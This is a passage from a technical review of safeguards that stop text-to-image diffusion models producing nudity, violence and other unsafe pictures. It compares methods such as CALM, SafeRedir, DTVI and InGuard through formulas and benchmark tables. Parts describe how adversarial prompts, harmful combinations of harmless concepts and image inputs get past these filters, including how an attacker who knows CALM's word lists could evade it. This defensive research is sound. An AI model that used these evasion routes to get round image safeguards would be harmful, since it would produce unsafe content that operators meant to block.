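An obvious training goal would be to make the edited embedding of the unsafe string match the encoder's output for the safe one. But a random string may also contain "topless", which is not on the list and therefore appears in both versions. ES would then learn to preserve it. The developers avoid this by running ES on both strings. With *E* for the encoder, *q* for the unsafe string, *a* for its safe copy and *b* for a COCO caption, training minimises

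*L* = ‖ES(*E*(*q*)) − ES(*E*(*a*))‖² + λ · ‖ES(*E*(*b*)) − *E*(*b*)‖²

where λ is 0.01.

This loss no longer trains ES to keep "topless", but it doesn't train ES to remove the word either. The word is in both strings, so the left term stays about the same whether ES keeps or removes it. ES still scores "topless" at 0.85 and "bare" at 0.40, presumably because their embeddings resemble that of "nude". The left term would also be zero if ES turned every prompt into the same embedding, and only the caption term, which has a small weight, prevents this.

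The training formula omits the strength α, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, but the main tests used 3. If α = 1 turns "nude" into "dressed", α = 3 moves the row three times as far in the same direction, well beyond "dressed". This probably strengthens the protection, but it also means the denoiser receives vectors that the encoder would not normally produce.

The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the percentage of unsafe content that each safeguard removed, as counted by NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for everything else. SLD ran at medium strength.

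| Safeguard | I2P, sexual | I2P, all categories | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31.31 |
| Negative prompt | 48.96 | 56.53 | 56.11 | 10.17 | 25.43 | 30.24 |
| SLD | 45.25 | 50.69 | 49.05 | 3.89 | 9.78 | 30.60 |
| ESD | 72.70 | 47.04 | 70.57 | 31.89 | 76.01 | 29.25 |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.23 | 42.29 | 38.38 | 42.88 | 79.86 | 30.84 |
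| SafeGen | 43.76 | – | 44.23 | 81.23 | 94.53 | 31.26 |
| ES | 93.03 | 81.91 | 91.22 | 98.92 | 94.99 | 30.22 |

These figures come from the earlier version of the work, which compared ES with nine safeguards. The revision compares it with eleven, including POSI, and again reports that ES is the most robust. In the table, ES leads by a wide margin everywhere except on MMA-Diffusion, where SafeGen nearly matched it. ES was least effective on hateful content, removing 70% of it.

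ES lowered the CLIP score on harmless prompts by 1.09, an effect its developers call negligible, though only ESD did worse. Combining ES with ESD removed 96% of the nudity on I2P and lowered the CLIP score to 26.89, so an operator who adds ES to another safeguard can't assume that harmless prompts will be unaffected.

ES is a separate network that users with a local copy could delete, so the developers also trained a text encoder to reproduce its output. This encoder removed 81% of the unsafe content on the three adversarial sets, compared with 95% for ES in the earlier tests. The encoder's CLIP score was slightly better, at 30.79.

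### SafeRedir: editing while the picture forms

ES edits the embedding once, before denoising starts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeRedir* that this can be too early, because a prompt such as "a person near a bathtub" may lead to nudity without containing an unsafe word. SafeRedir checks the prompt embedding, the current latent and the step number at every denoising step, and edits the embedding if it classifies the combination as unsafe. It then keeps the edited version for several steps so that the denoiser doesn't switch back and forth between embeddings.

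The team tested which of these inputs the detector needs. IGMU is a benchmark with matched unsafe and harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of unsafe cases that the detector caught. This is either an average over all steps or the share of cases caught at one or more steps.

| Detector's input | IGMU, average | IGMU, any step | MMA-Diffusion, average | MMA-Diffusion, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
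| Prompt embedding | 89.17 | 97.20 | 51.68 | 93.50 |
| Latent | 66.98 | 93.76 | 42.37 | 90.12 |
| Both | 99.46 | 99.60 | 64.29 | 99.22 |
| Both, with the step number | 99.73 | 99.98 | 74.72 | 99.60 |

The latent adds useful information only after the early steps. Until then it is mostly noise, and a detector given only the latent does little better than guessing. The two percentages for the prompt embedding alone differ by more than 40 points on MMA-Diffusion, which is puzzling. The embedding doesn't change between steps, so a detector with no other input should give the same answer every time, and the percentages should be equal.

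SafeRedir acts as soon as any step looks unsafe, so the high "any step" figures are the relevant ones for protection. The same rule also creates more opportunities for false alarms, which these figures don't measure. If a harmless prompt had a 1% chance of being flagged at each of 50 independent steps, SafeRedir would edit it 39% of the time. The real rate would be lower because consecutive steps are very similar.

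For each token, a second part of the network predicts a shift Δ, a mask *m* that marks how much the token needs changing, and a strength α between 0 and 1. The edited row is

*e*′ = *e* + α · ‖*e*‖ · *m*Δ / (‖*m*Δ‖ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction has a length of about one, so α determines how far the row moves relative to its own length. A row of length 20 with an α of 0.3 moves by 6.

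As printed, this formula largely cancels the mask. Dividing *m*Δ by its length gives the same vector whether *m* is 0.9 or 0.1, so the mask has an effect only when it is practically zero. Unless the software rounds small mask values down to zero, α has to protect harmless tokens instead of the mask.

Training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the unsafe concept. For each pair, the target shift is the safe embedding minus the unsafe one, and the mask should select the rows where the two embeddings differ most. Further losses train the detector and pull the edited embedding toward the safe one. In the paper's example, a naked woman on a rock by a waterfall becomes a clothed woman in the same place. DES, by contrast, trains its encoder to move unsafe prompts toward unrelated scenes.

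Liu and colleagues compared several simpler edits before settling on this design. In the table, "removed" is the percentage of cases where the unwanted concept disappeared, and "person" is the percentage of pictures where a detector still found a person.

| Edit | Removed | Person | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between safe and unsafe embeddings | 14.27 | 80.00 | 0.51 | 285.65 |
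| Learned shift | 60.40 | 97.20 | 0.26 | 109.33 |
| Learned shift, strength 1.5 | 88.00 | 97.20 | 0.26 | 107.42 |
| Learned shift, strength 2 | 96.80 | 98.40 | 0.31 | 138.28 |
| Learned shift, strength 2, with mask | 92.40 | 99.60 | 0.27 | 123.95 |
| Learned shift, strength 3 | 99.87 | 98.40 | 0.39 | 200.72 |

Adding a ready-made difference between two embeddings worked badly, which suggests that the right shift depends on the prompt. Increasing the strength removed more of the concept but also changed more of the picture. The mask reduced the unwanted changes but lowered protection by a few points.

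The share of pictures that still show a person roughly indicates how much of the harmless part of an unsafe request survives. SafeRedir also reports this share for methods that erase nudity by changing the model's weights: 79% for ESD, 77% for AdvUnlearn and 61% for Receler. In one case, AdvUnlearn replaced a lake with flowers and plants, so erasing nudity can also remove harmless scenery.

SafeRedir needs no change to the generator and reports that it transfers to other models in the Stable Diffusion family. Its three main targets were nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches. Success on these doesn't establish that the method would work on violence or hatred, which are less tied to a single visible feature.

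### Safe Text Embedding Guidance: using the picture's own score

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also edits the embedding during denoising but trains no network to do so. At any step, the denoiser's noise prediction implies an estimate of the finished picture. Safe Text Embedding Guidance (STG) gives this estimate to a safety function *g*, which scores how safe it looks. It then adjusts the embedding to raise the score. In its general form, such an update is

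*c* ← *c* + ρ · ∂*g*/∂*c*

where *c* is the prompt embedding and ρ the step size. The gradient shows how a small change in each number of the embedding would affect the predicted picture's safety.

PromptSan-Modify takes similar steps, but a text classifier guides them. STG scores the predicted image instead, so an edit that scores as safe is less likely to produce an unsafe image. SafeRedir learns in advance which shifts lead to safe embeddings, while STG recomputes the shift for every image. STG needs no training pairs, but it relies on a safety function trained by others and can miss whatever that function misses.

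STG also slows generation. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) reports 17.70 seconds per image with STG and 5.52 without it. Much of the difference probably comes from calculating the gradient, which requires backpropagating through the denoiser.

The STG paper reports that STG consistently outperforms both trained and training-free methods. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, STG reduced the success rate of Ring-A-Bell attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 79.7% to 45.6%, the same rate as ESD, and did worse than ESD on two other attacks. But its images for COCO captions had the best FID of the methods tested, at 21.74. Neither ranking is conclusive, because each team ran the competing methods itself and STG's results depend on the safety function and step size.

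### Subtracting an unsafe direction

Simpler methods assume that unsafe content corresponds to a direction in the embedding space. If *u* is a vector of length one in that direction, a safeguard could subtract a fixed amount of *u* from every prompt. This would also push away prompts that had no unsafe content to begin with. Projection removes only as much of *u* as the embedding contains:

*e*′ = *e* − (*e* · *u*) *u*

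The dot product *e* · *u* measures how far *e* extends along *u*, so the result has no component in that direction.

In this invented two-dimensional example, the horizontal dimension stands for injury, which the safeguard treats as unsafe, and the vertical dimension stands for medicine. The unsafe direction is therefore *u* = (1, 0).

| Prompt | Before | After | Cosine similarity of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
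| A mutilated body in a morgue | (0.96, 0.28) | (0, 0.28) | 0.28 |
| A surgeon stitching a wound | (0.60, 0.80) | (0, 0.80) | 0.80 |
| A doctor's waiting room | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 |

For the surgeon prompt, the dot product is 0.60, and subtracting 0.60 · (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.80), which points in exactly the same direction as the waiting-room prompt. A real embedding has hundreds of other dimensions that would still distinguish the two. But injury was part of what the harmless surgeon prompt described, and the image might well omit the wound.

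A single direction is unlikely to cover nudity, violence and hatred together, so a safeguard can collect several directions in a matrix *U*, with columns of length one at right angles to each other. The projection then becomes

*e*′ = *e* − *UU*ᵀ*e*

and removes everything that lies in the subspace these directions span.

SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is an early safeguard of this kind and requires no training. According to *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), it adjusts each token's row using the embeddings of a list of negative prompts. Park and colleagues describe this adjustment as a projection away from a single toxic subspace, which is the same for all prompts. In their tests, SAFREE lowered Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 79.7% to 27.8%, a better result than STG's or ESD's.

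### Does one unsafe subspace exist?

*Keep It CALM* examines whether a single subspace can represent unsafe content in general. Such a subspace would have to capture unsafe prompts beyond the examples used to build it (coverage), and removing it would have to leave harmless prompts intact (selectivity).

Park and colleagues had a language model write 30 unsafe terms for each of I2P's seven categories. They encoded the terms with Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder and compared the subspaces from different groups of terms. The overlap score they used is 1 when two subspaces coincide. For random subspaces it averages *k*/*d*, where *k* is the number of directions in each subspace and *d* is 768, the length of the embedding. With eight directions, the random average is about 0.01.

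To check coverage, they first built two subspaces for the same category from separate samples of its terms. The subspaces' overlap was 0.342 with five terms in each sample and 0.646 with 20, so the result depended heavily on which terms were chosen. Harmless categories had similar scores of 0.372 and 0.728. But the larger samples can't have been fully separate, because two samples of 20 from a list of 30 must share at least ten terms, which raises the overlap score.

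Next they compared different categories. The average overlap between unsafe categories was 0.028, close to the 0.021 between unrelated harmless categories and well below the 0.076 between groups of dog breeds. They conclude that harassment, nudity, violence and the other unsafe categories share no compact structure.

This test would miss any shift away from harmless terms that all unsafe terms share. The shift would be part of each category's average, which the team subtracted before building that category's subspace. Another of the team's experiments suggests that something like this shared shift exists. A linear classifier, which uses a single direction and a threshold, caught 94.5% of unsafe terms that it had not seen in training and wrongly flagged only 3.4% of general harmless terms.

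The team also built a subspace from six categories and measured how much of the seventh it captured. It captured much less of the seventh than of the other six, and adding more directions didn't close the gap. Some of this gap was to be expected, since the six categories were scored on the same terms used to build the subspace. Scoring them on new terms would have made the comparison fairer.

An operator could respond by removing more directions. To estimate how many this would take, Park and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the unsafe terms, which is 1 if they all vary along one line and *n* if they vary equally in *n* directions. It was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. The number of terms limits these values, since the 30 terms in a category can vary in at most 29 directions and all 210 terms in at most 209. Any list of 210 varied phrases might come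 close to that limit, and the paper gives no figure for a harmless list of the same size.

The evidence on selectivity is stronger. The team compiled 150 harmless terms from fields close to unsafe content, such as combat sports, military history, film stunts, emergency medicine and butchery. The classifier that wrongly flagged 3.4% of general terms flagged 27% of these. Two of the words, "bleeding" and "skinning", are also on the unsafe lists. Each has the same embedding on both lists, so no method that uses only the word's own vector could classify it correctly on both.

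When the team projected out a pooled unsafe subspace, unsafe terms changed most, followed by terms from these neighbouring fields and then general harmless terms. Removing more directions did more damage, first to the neighbouring terms and eventually to the general ones. The same pattern appeared with two other text encoders.

A small subspace therefore misses some unsafe content, while a large one degrades the results of legitimate requests about surgery, boxing or war. The coverage tests are less conclusive than the paper suggests, but the damage to neighbouring subjects is clear. The two-dimensional surgeon example shows the same problem.

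### CALM: choosing the correction for each prompt

The team's own safeguard, Counterfactual Adaptive Local Modulation (CALM), replaces the list of unsafe terms with pairs that match each unsafe term to a harmless counterpart, such as "overdose" to "medicine" or "noose" to "cord". Subtracting the embedding of "medical study" from that of "autopsy" should cancel the medical content they share and leave mainly the disturbing part. Projecting along that difference would distort the depiction of the surgeon less than projecting along the embedding of "autopsy" itself.

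CALM first decides which categories apply to a prompt. For each pair, it calculates the margin

*m* = cos(*x*, *u*) − cos(*x*, *b*)

where *x* is the summary embedding of the prompt, *u* that of the unsafe term and *b* that of its counterpart. A positive margin means that the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines the 30 margins in a category into one score, then selects up to three categories with positive scores. If there are none, it leaves the prompt unchanged.

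The score is meant to approximate the largest margin, but with the published settings it can behave more like an average. Suppose a prompt has a margin of 0.10 for one pair and −0.02 for the other 29. The formula gives

0.1 · log[(*e*^1.0 + 29 · *e*^−0.2) / 30] ≈ −0.013

where *e* here is the base of natural logarithms. The score is negative, so CALM would not select the category even though one pair clearly matched.

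For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between unsafe and harmless terms and scales the result to length one. This gives the category's unsafe direction, *q*. It then changes a token's vector *h* to

*h*′ = *h* − max(0, *q* · *h* + 0.05‖*h*‖) · *q*

If several categories apply, CALM finds the smallest change that satisfies the condition for all of them. The projection is one-sided, meaning it affects only tokens on the unsafe side or within a small margin of it. The following example compares it with an ordinary projection for *q* = (1, 0).

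| Token vector | Ordinary projection | CALM |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.80) | (0, 0.80) | (−0.05, 0.80) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.05, 1) |
| (−0.60, 0.80) | (0, 0.80) | (−0.60, 0.80) |

CALM leaves the last vector unchanged because it is already safe, while the ordinary projection moves it toward the unsafe side. But CALM changes the top vector slightly more than the ordinary projection does, so once it has selected a category, it changes a word that points in the unsafe direction at least as much. Any advantage for the surgeon must come from choosing a better direction or from not selecting the category at all.

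The pairing also matters less than the method's description implies. The average difference between paired terms equals the average of the unsafe terms minus the average of the harmless ones, so shuffling the pairs would not change *q*. The published lists, read in order, pair "naked" with "biology" and "breasts" with "singing", so one entry may be out of place. Such a mistake would affect only the choice of categories. CALM therefore still applies one fixed direction per category, and the prompt determines which of the seven it uses.

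The denoiser may add unsafe content even after this edit, so CALM makes another correction during the first 30% of the denoising steps. It predicts the noise for a category's unsafe terms and for its harmless terms, and uses the difference as the unsafe direction at each location in the latent. It then measures how far the user's prompt shifts the predicted noise in that direction. Classifier-free guidance would amplify this shift. If the shift extends 0.2 along the unsafe direction, CALM subtracts three times that amount, leaving −0.4, which pushes the image toward the harmless terms. The correction is capped at the size of the whole shift.

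### How well CALM works

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack columns show the percentage of attacks that produced nudity according to NudeNet, and the other two measure the effect on COCO captions.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 80.2 | 96.2 | 24.53 | 31.2 |
| ESD | 45.6 | 33.6 | 62.7 | 27.78 | 30.6 |
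| UCE | 11.4 | 26.5 | 41.4 | 25.29 | 30.3 |
| SLD | 64.6 | 69.0 | 93.6 | 28.93 | 30.6 |
| SAFREE | 27.8 | 28.4 | 60.3 | 26.44 | 30.8 |
| STG | 45.6 | 53.5 | 84.6 | 21.74 | 30.6 |
| CALM | 7.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 24.68 | 30.9 |

CALM gave the best protection against all three attacks and barely affected ordinary captions. It took 7.69 seconds per image, about 40% longer than the unprotected model but less than half as long as STG. With word lists from two other language models, MMA-Diffusion's success rate was 12.2% and 21.3%, so the choice of words matters somewhat, but the original list was not unusually lucky.

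CALM also helped on newer generators, though its effect varied more. It lowered Ring-A-Bell's success rate from 62.0% to 19.0% on OmniGen2 but only from 73.4% to 43.0% on FLUX.1, where SAFREE had almost no effect.

On 379 I2P prompts covering other kinds of harm, CALM lowered the average unsafe rate across the seven categories from 37.8% to 15.9%, as judged by a vision-language model. When a different model judged the images, CALM's lead over the best rival, a strengthened version of SLD, nearly disappeared.

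The team removed parts of CALM to see which ones mattered, using three samples of 30 prompts.

| Version | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| One pooled projection for all prompts | 45.6 ± 6.9 |
| CALM without the edit to the embedding | 28.9 ± 1.9 |
| CALM without the correction during denoising | 10.0 ± 6.7 |
| CALM with up to seven categories per prompt | 6.7 ± 5.8 |
| Complete CALM | 6.7 ± 5.8 |

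The edit to the embedding provides most of the protection. Leaving out the correction during denoising made a difference of about one prompt in 30, well within the variation between samples. Allowing seven categories instead of three did not change the success rate but slightly lowered the CLIP score. These results support replacing the pooled subspace with contrasts between unsafe and harmless terms, but they provide little evidence about whether the more elaborate parts of CALM are worth including.

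Park and colleagues designed CALM to preserve harmless requests about subjects such as surgery, combat sports or history, but they measured this only on embeddings and gave examples without scores for generated images. In the embedding tests, they compared three edits with 16 directions each. Using contrasts preserved harmless terms better than using a pooled unsafe subspace, and selecting categories helped further.

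CALM acknowledges that it remains vulnerable to adversarial prompts written by someone who knows its word lists and thresholds. Such an attacker could look for a prompt whose summary embedding stays closer to the harmless terms in every category, so that CALM would select nothing and apply neither correction.

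## What each method assumes about where unsafe content arises

A prompt's wording determines its embedding, which guides the denoiser as it generates the image. A safeguard can block unsafe content at any of these stages, so its success doesn't show that the content originated at the stage it changed. For example, retraining the text encoder can stop a generator from producing nudes even if the denoiser's training images are the reason it produced so many. Failures are more informative, because if unsafe images still appear after a safeguard has made one stage safe, the content must have another source.

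The table lists three assumptions, each with a result that would count against it.

| Assumed source | Methods | What would show it wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | POSI, IPR, SPOT | Prompts without risky words often produce unsafe pictures | Over 75% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for "japanese body" were explicit nudes |
| The meaning the encoder assigns | GuardT2I, SafeGuider, SafeText, DES, Embedding Sanitizer, CALM | Embeddings that seem safe still produce unsafe pictures | On P4D, 17% of the nudity remained after SafeGuider's checks and repairs |
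| What the denoiser can draw | ESD, UCE, SLD | A change to the text side alone removes nearly all unsafe pictures | DES cut the unsafe ratio on four attack sets from 78.04% to 0.52% by retraining only the encoder |

The "japanese body" result refutes the strict version of the first assumption, but rewriters only need a weaker version, that some sentence close to the request produces a safe picture. A request that no rewording could make safe would refute this weaker version. SPOT ran out of attempts on some prompts, but a longer search might have found safe rewordings.

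All the pictures for "japanese body" came from one prompt embedding, yet some were nudes and others were not, because the starting noise differed. The embedding determines only how likely an unsafe picture is, so even a perfect classifier of embeddings would misjudge some pictures. Consistent with this, SafeRedir's detector caught more unsafe cases when it received the latent as well as the prompt embedding.

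This limit matters most for GuardT2I and for SafeGuider's classifier, which pass an accepted embedding to the denoiser unchanged. Methods that retrain the encoder or edit the embedding only need to produce an embedding whose odds of yielding an unsafe image are close to zero. DES seems to have achieved this for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The DES result also suggests that this denoiser adds little nudity when the text contains no cue for it. On four newer generators, however, 9% to 22% of images were still unsafe after the same treatment. Either the denoisers in those generators add unsafe content themselves, or one of each generator's several encoders still passed it on. Counting the unsafe images each generator produces from an empty prompt would help separate these explanations, because the unsafe content could not have come from the text.

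### Where the soft prompt belongs

PromptGuard doesn't fit into a single row of the table. Its four vectors enter with the token embeddings, before the encoder, but training optimizes them using the denoiser's noise-prediction error. Training never measures whether the wording or the embedding looks safe. PromptGuard assumes that the frozen denoiser will generate a safe version of the scene if the text input steers it strongly enough toward one.

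This assumption would be wrong if there were an unsafe request that no suffix could override. About 12% of PromptGuard's images for political prompts remained unsafe, but better training might lower that figure, so it isn't proof that such a request exists.

POSI and AdvUnlearn also intervene at one stage of the pipeline but are trained using the output of a later stage. SafeText is trained using only the text encoder's output, so it relies much more on the assumption that safety can be measured well in the embedding.

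Yuan and colleagues noticed that PromptGuard and POSI sometimes produce nearly identical images from the same unsafe prompt. They suggest that both methods move the prompt to its nearest "safe neighbor", and that the frozen generator then produces its usual image of the remaining harmless content.

The second half of this explanation is plausible. Both methods used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and if they started from the same noise, it would have fixed much of the layout. The first half has less support. Neither method is trained to make the shortest possible move, and the paper gives no distances between the two results. The two embeddings also differ even when the pictures look alike, because CLIP's causal mask keeps the rows for the user's words unchanged under PromptGuard, whereas POSI replaces the words.

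On sexual prompts, POSI left about 30 times as many unsafe pictures as PromptGuard. If both methods usually arrived at the same safe request, they should be about equally safe, so the resemblance probably appears mainly when both succeed.

### DTVI: editing the embedding, then the denoiser's response

*DTVI* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2026) argues that changing the text side alone is not enough, because editing a few tokens leaves unsafe meaning in other rows of the prompt embedding, which still reach the denoiser. Its example is the prompt "a woman, renaissance style, art", which contains no explicit word but may still imply a nude.

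DTVI edits the whole prompt embedding and then weakens the unsafe response inside the denoiser. It treats every prompt this way, so it can't fail by misclassifying an unsafe prompt as safe, but it also alters harmless ones.

With *X* for the prompt embedding and *w*_c for a direction of length one that represents unsafe category *c*, the first edit is

*X*′ = *X* − λ · Σ (*Xw*_c) *w*_cᵀ

where the sum runs over seven categories and λ is 1. This subtracts from each row the parts that lie along the unsafe directions. Tan and colleagues found the directions by training a linear classifier on unsafe prompts alone. Each direction therefore separates one kind of harm from the other six, and features common to all seven largely cancel out.

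A second edit can supply what is missing by subtracting the average difference between unsafe prompts and matching safe ones, such as "a naked woman" and "a clothed woman". DTVI then limits the total change to a tenth of the embedding's size.

During denoising, DTVI changes the features *h* that each cross-attention layer produces:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ max(0, 2 · ⟨*h*, *v*_c⟩) · *v*_c

Here *v*_c is the direction of the average difference in features, at that layer and step, between prompts with an unsafe word and the same prompts without it. If *h* extends 0.3 along *v*_c, the formula subtracts 0.6 and leaves −0.3. It doesn't change features that already point the other way.

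The second stage acts on cross-attention, where the text enters the denoiser. Although Tan and colleagues call this a visual intervention, it targets content that the prompt embedding introduced. It would not directly remove content that the denoiser's other layers added.

The team tested each stage alone on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the percentage reduction in pictures that a vision-language model judged unsafe. FID here measures how much the safeguard changed the pictures generated from COCO captions.

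| Active stage | I2P, sexual | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Average | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding only | 80.00 | 55.62 | 26.96 | 54.19 | 19.30 |
| Denoiser only | 73.97 | 90.00 | 68.75 | 77.57 | 12.66 |
| Both | 94.74 | 97.50 | 86.73 | 92.99 | 20.54 |

The embedding edit did slightly better on prompts from ordinary users. However, the I2P percentages seem to rest on only about 75 unsafe baseline pictures, so the gap is four or five pictures. The denoiser stage was far more effective on adversarial prompts and changed harmless pictures less.

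The stages complement each other. If they stopped unsafe pictures independently, the embedding edit would leave 20% of them on I2P and the denoiser stage would leave 26% of those, or about 5% of the original number. This matches the measured result. On P4D, the same calculation predicts a reduction of 77%, but the two stages together achieved 87%. The edit may weaken some adversarial prompts enough for the denoiser stage to prevent the unsafe pictures they would otherwise produce.

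These results don't show that every text-side edit would do as badly as DTVI's, which is weak by design because of its limit of a tenth. When the team varied this limit in the complete system, protection rose from 68.42% to 92.92%, but FID worsened from 15.37 to 27.68. SafeRedir also changes only the embedding, but it uses the latent to decide when and how. It averaged 86.8% on the same three sets in the team's own tests, and its FID was 4.43.

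In CALM's ablation, by contrast, the embedding edit provided most of the protection. But CALM corrects the denoiser only during the early steps, whereas DTVI limits the text edit and applies its denoiser stage throughout. Each ablation's result therefore depends partly on how strongly the developers set each stage, and neither shows where unsafe content arises.

Even with both stages, DTVI removed an average of 94.43% of unsafe images across four sexual-content sets, but only 62.44% on Ring-A-Bell's violent prompts.

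### InGuard: how much each stage contributes

The *InGuard* paper gives more detail about the separate stages. Alibaba's guard screens the prompt and then checks the latent. It was tested on five recent generators, with sexual content, gore and five protected cartoon characters counted as unsafe.

InGuard first uses a small network to grade each prompt from the average of its embedding's rows. It refuses some flagged prompts. For the rest, it replaces one token at a time to estimate which ones carry the risk, then projects those tokens away from a subspace built from up to 34 English and Chinese terms.

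The last stage examines the picture while it forms. These generators predict a velocity *v*, the direction from noise to the finished latent. With *z* for the current latent and *t* for progress from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), an estimate of the finished latent is

*ẑ* = *z* + (1 − *t*) · *v*

A classifier checks this estimate after 44% to 50% of the steps. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was at most 1.71 percentage points below that of a classifier run on the finished image.

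The developers caution that their test of the complete system doesn't separate the effects of its stages, but their other measurements allow a rough estimate. The prompt classifier flagged 95.1% to 98.8% of the prompts that led to unsafe pictures. The edit alone made 29.9% to 67.6% of those pictures safe. The two middle columns of this table combine these rates with the results for the unprotected generators. All figures in the table are percentages of requests that did not deliver an unsafe picture, counting refusals as safe.

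| Generator | No safeguard | Edit flagged prompts (estimate) | Refuse flagged prompts (estimate) | InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0 | 83.4 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7 | 76.0 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3 | 60.1 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 56.7 | 85.3 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| InternVL-U | 48.2 | 74.9 | 97.4 | 98.2 |

Editing the embedding alone would leave far too many unsafe pictures, especially on HunyuanImage. Refusing every flagged prompt would be about as safe as using the complete system, so on these prompts the embedding already contains nearly all the information needed to avoid unsafe pictures, and the later stages add little safety.

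Those stages mainly reduce unnecessary refusals. Checking the latent lets InGuard check for evidence about the picture before it refuses a borderline prompt. The prompt classifier flagged 35% to 47% of the requests that would have produced a safe picture, many of which had risky wording. It also flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts. The complete system refused or noticeably altered 2.6% to 4.5% of clearly harmless requests.

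The classifier's high detection rate was measured on prompts from the same pipeline as its training prompts, although from different source images. Prompts from real users or attackers could be harder to recognise, which would leave more unsafe content for the latent check to detect. The developers list adversarial rewriting as a problem for future work.

### Reading the guidance signal

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, look for unsafe content in the two runs of the denoiser, with and without the prompt, that classifier-free guidance already requires at each step. Their detector, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), compares the activations of one middle layer in the two runs:

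*D* = *H*(*c*) − *H*(∅)

where *H*(*c*) is the layer's activation with the prompt embedding and *H*(∅) is its activation with the generator's "no condition" input. For each channel of the layer, CSTI records the average of *D* and its typical magnitude at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. A linear classifier turns these numbers into a risk score. If the score is too high, CSTI stops the generation at step 15, which saves 61% to 72% of the usual time.

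The team trained a separate detector for each generator and type of harm, using 144 examples of the harm, 256 harmless examples and no adversarial prompts. This table gives the range of average detection rates across five generators, with every detector set to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

| Detector | What it reads | Unsafe prompts caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Prompt embedding | 40.3–42.8 |
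| GuardT2I | Text decoded from the prompt embedding | 39.9–41.8 |
| DAG | Cross-attention maps | 42.7–60.0 |
| Wukong | Early denoiser features | 76.2–86.9 |
| IGD | Predicted noise | 75.9–90.8 |
| CSTI | Difference between the two guidance runs | 92.4–95.8 |

The signal appears early. At step 5 alone, the detector caught 88.4% of prompts for nudity and 85.2% of those for violence.

DAG also reads the denoiser but did only somewhat better than the two text-side systems, so the choice of signal and classifier matters as well as the stage. The comparison also can't show whether unsafe content is easier to detect in the denoiser than in the prompt embedding, because Li and colleagues didn't report a control: a linear classifier trained on the prompt embedding with the same 400 examples. InGuard's high detection rate suggests that such a classifier might do much better than Latent Guard or GuardT2I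 did here. The GuardT2I paper also reported far better results for its system than Li and colleagues did at the same false positive rate.

The calculation also limits what CSTI can detect. Both runs start from the same latent, so *D* measures what the prompt adds at that step. If the denoiser tended to draw something unsafe whatever the prompt, this would affect both runs and largely cancel out. CSTI's success is therefore evidence about how the denoiser interprets the text. InGuard's latent check does not have this limit, because it examines the emerging picture whatever caused its content.

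Li and colleagues also tested 1,600 harmless prompts that closely resemble unsafe ones, after adapting every trainable detector with 200 similar examples. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 respectively, CSTI wrongly flagged 5.27% and 8.25% of these prompts, Latent Guard 16.38% and 14.20%, and GuardT2I 32.50% and 26.13%. Reading the denoiser may help with such borderline requests, although DAG, a much weaker detector, had rates close to CSTI's, at 7.78% and 8.11%.

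### Combinations of harmless concepts

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2026) found that generators readily combine concepts that are harmless on their own into harmful pictures. A method that scores one token or one listed concept at a time can miss such a request. Latent Guard would find no match on its list, and Embedding Sanitizer might give every word a low score.

SafeGuider and InGuard judge the prompt as a whole, so they could in principle learn that a combination is harmful. But they would need suitable training examples, and nobody can list every combination in advance. Two existing image-safety detectors, after being trained on some combinations, did worse on combinations they had not seen. A classifier of prompt embeddings would probably have the same difficulty.

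### Pictures as input

Many newer systems accept pictures along with the prompt, so unsafe content can bypass the text encoder. If a user supplies an explicit photograph and types only "make the lighting warmer", a text-side safeguard would check only that harmless sentence. DES showed this weakness on Stable Diffusion's inpainting version.

Zhang and colleagues tested a subtler case in which every input is harmless. They gave each system either a text prompt that combined two concepts, two pictures to merge, or one picture and an instruction to add the other concept. Each test had 510 cases. The table shows the percentage of results that contained both concepts and were harmful. The team used OpenAI's GPT-image-2 through the commercial interface and ran the other two systems on its own machines.

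| System | Text prompt | Two pictures to merge | Picture to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-2 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 76.6 | 40.6 | 29.0 |
| Step1x | 81.2 | – | 34.1 |

GPT-image-2 included both concepts in 88% of its pictures from text but in only 41% of its edits, so the lower figures for editing don't mean that the systems recognised the danger. When an edit did include both, the result was harmful in 70% to 73% of cases, depending on the system. Better editing tools could therefore produce more harmful pictures unless their safeguards also improve.

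In the merging test, each harmful combination came from the images, so a safeguard that reads only the text prompt could not detect it. PromptGuard leaves image inputs to future work and notes that, with them, the generator would respond to both the text and the source image.

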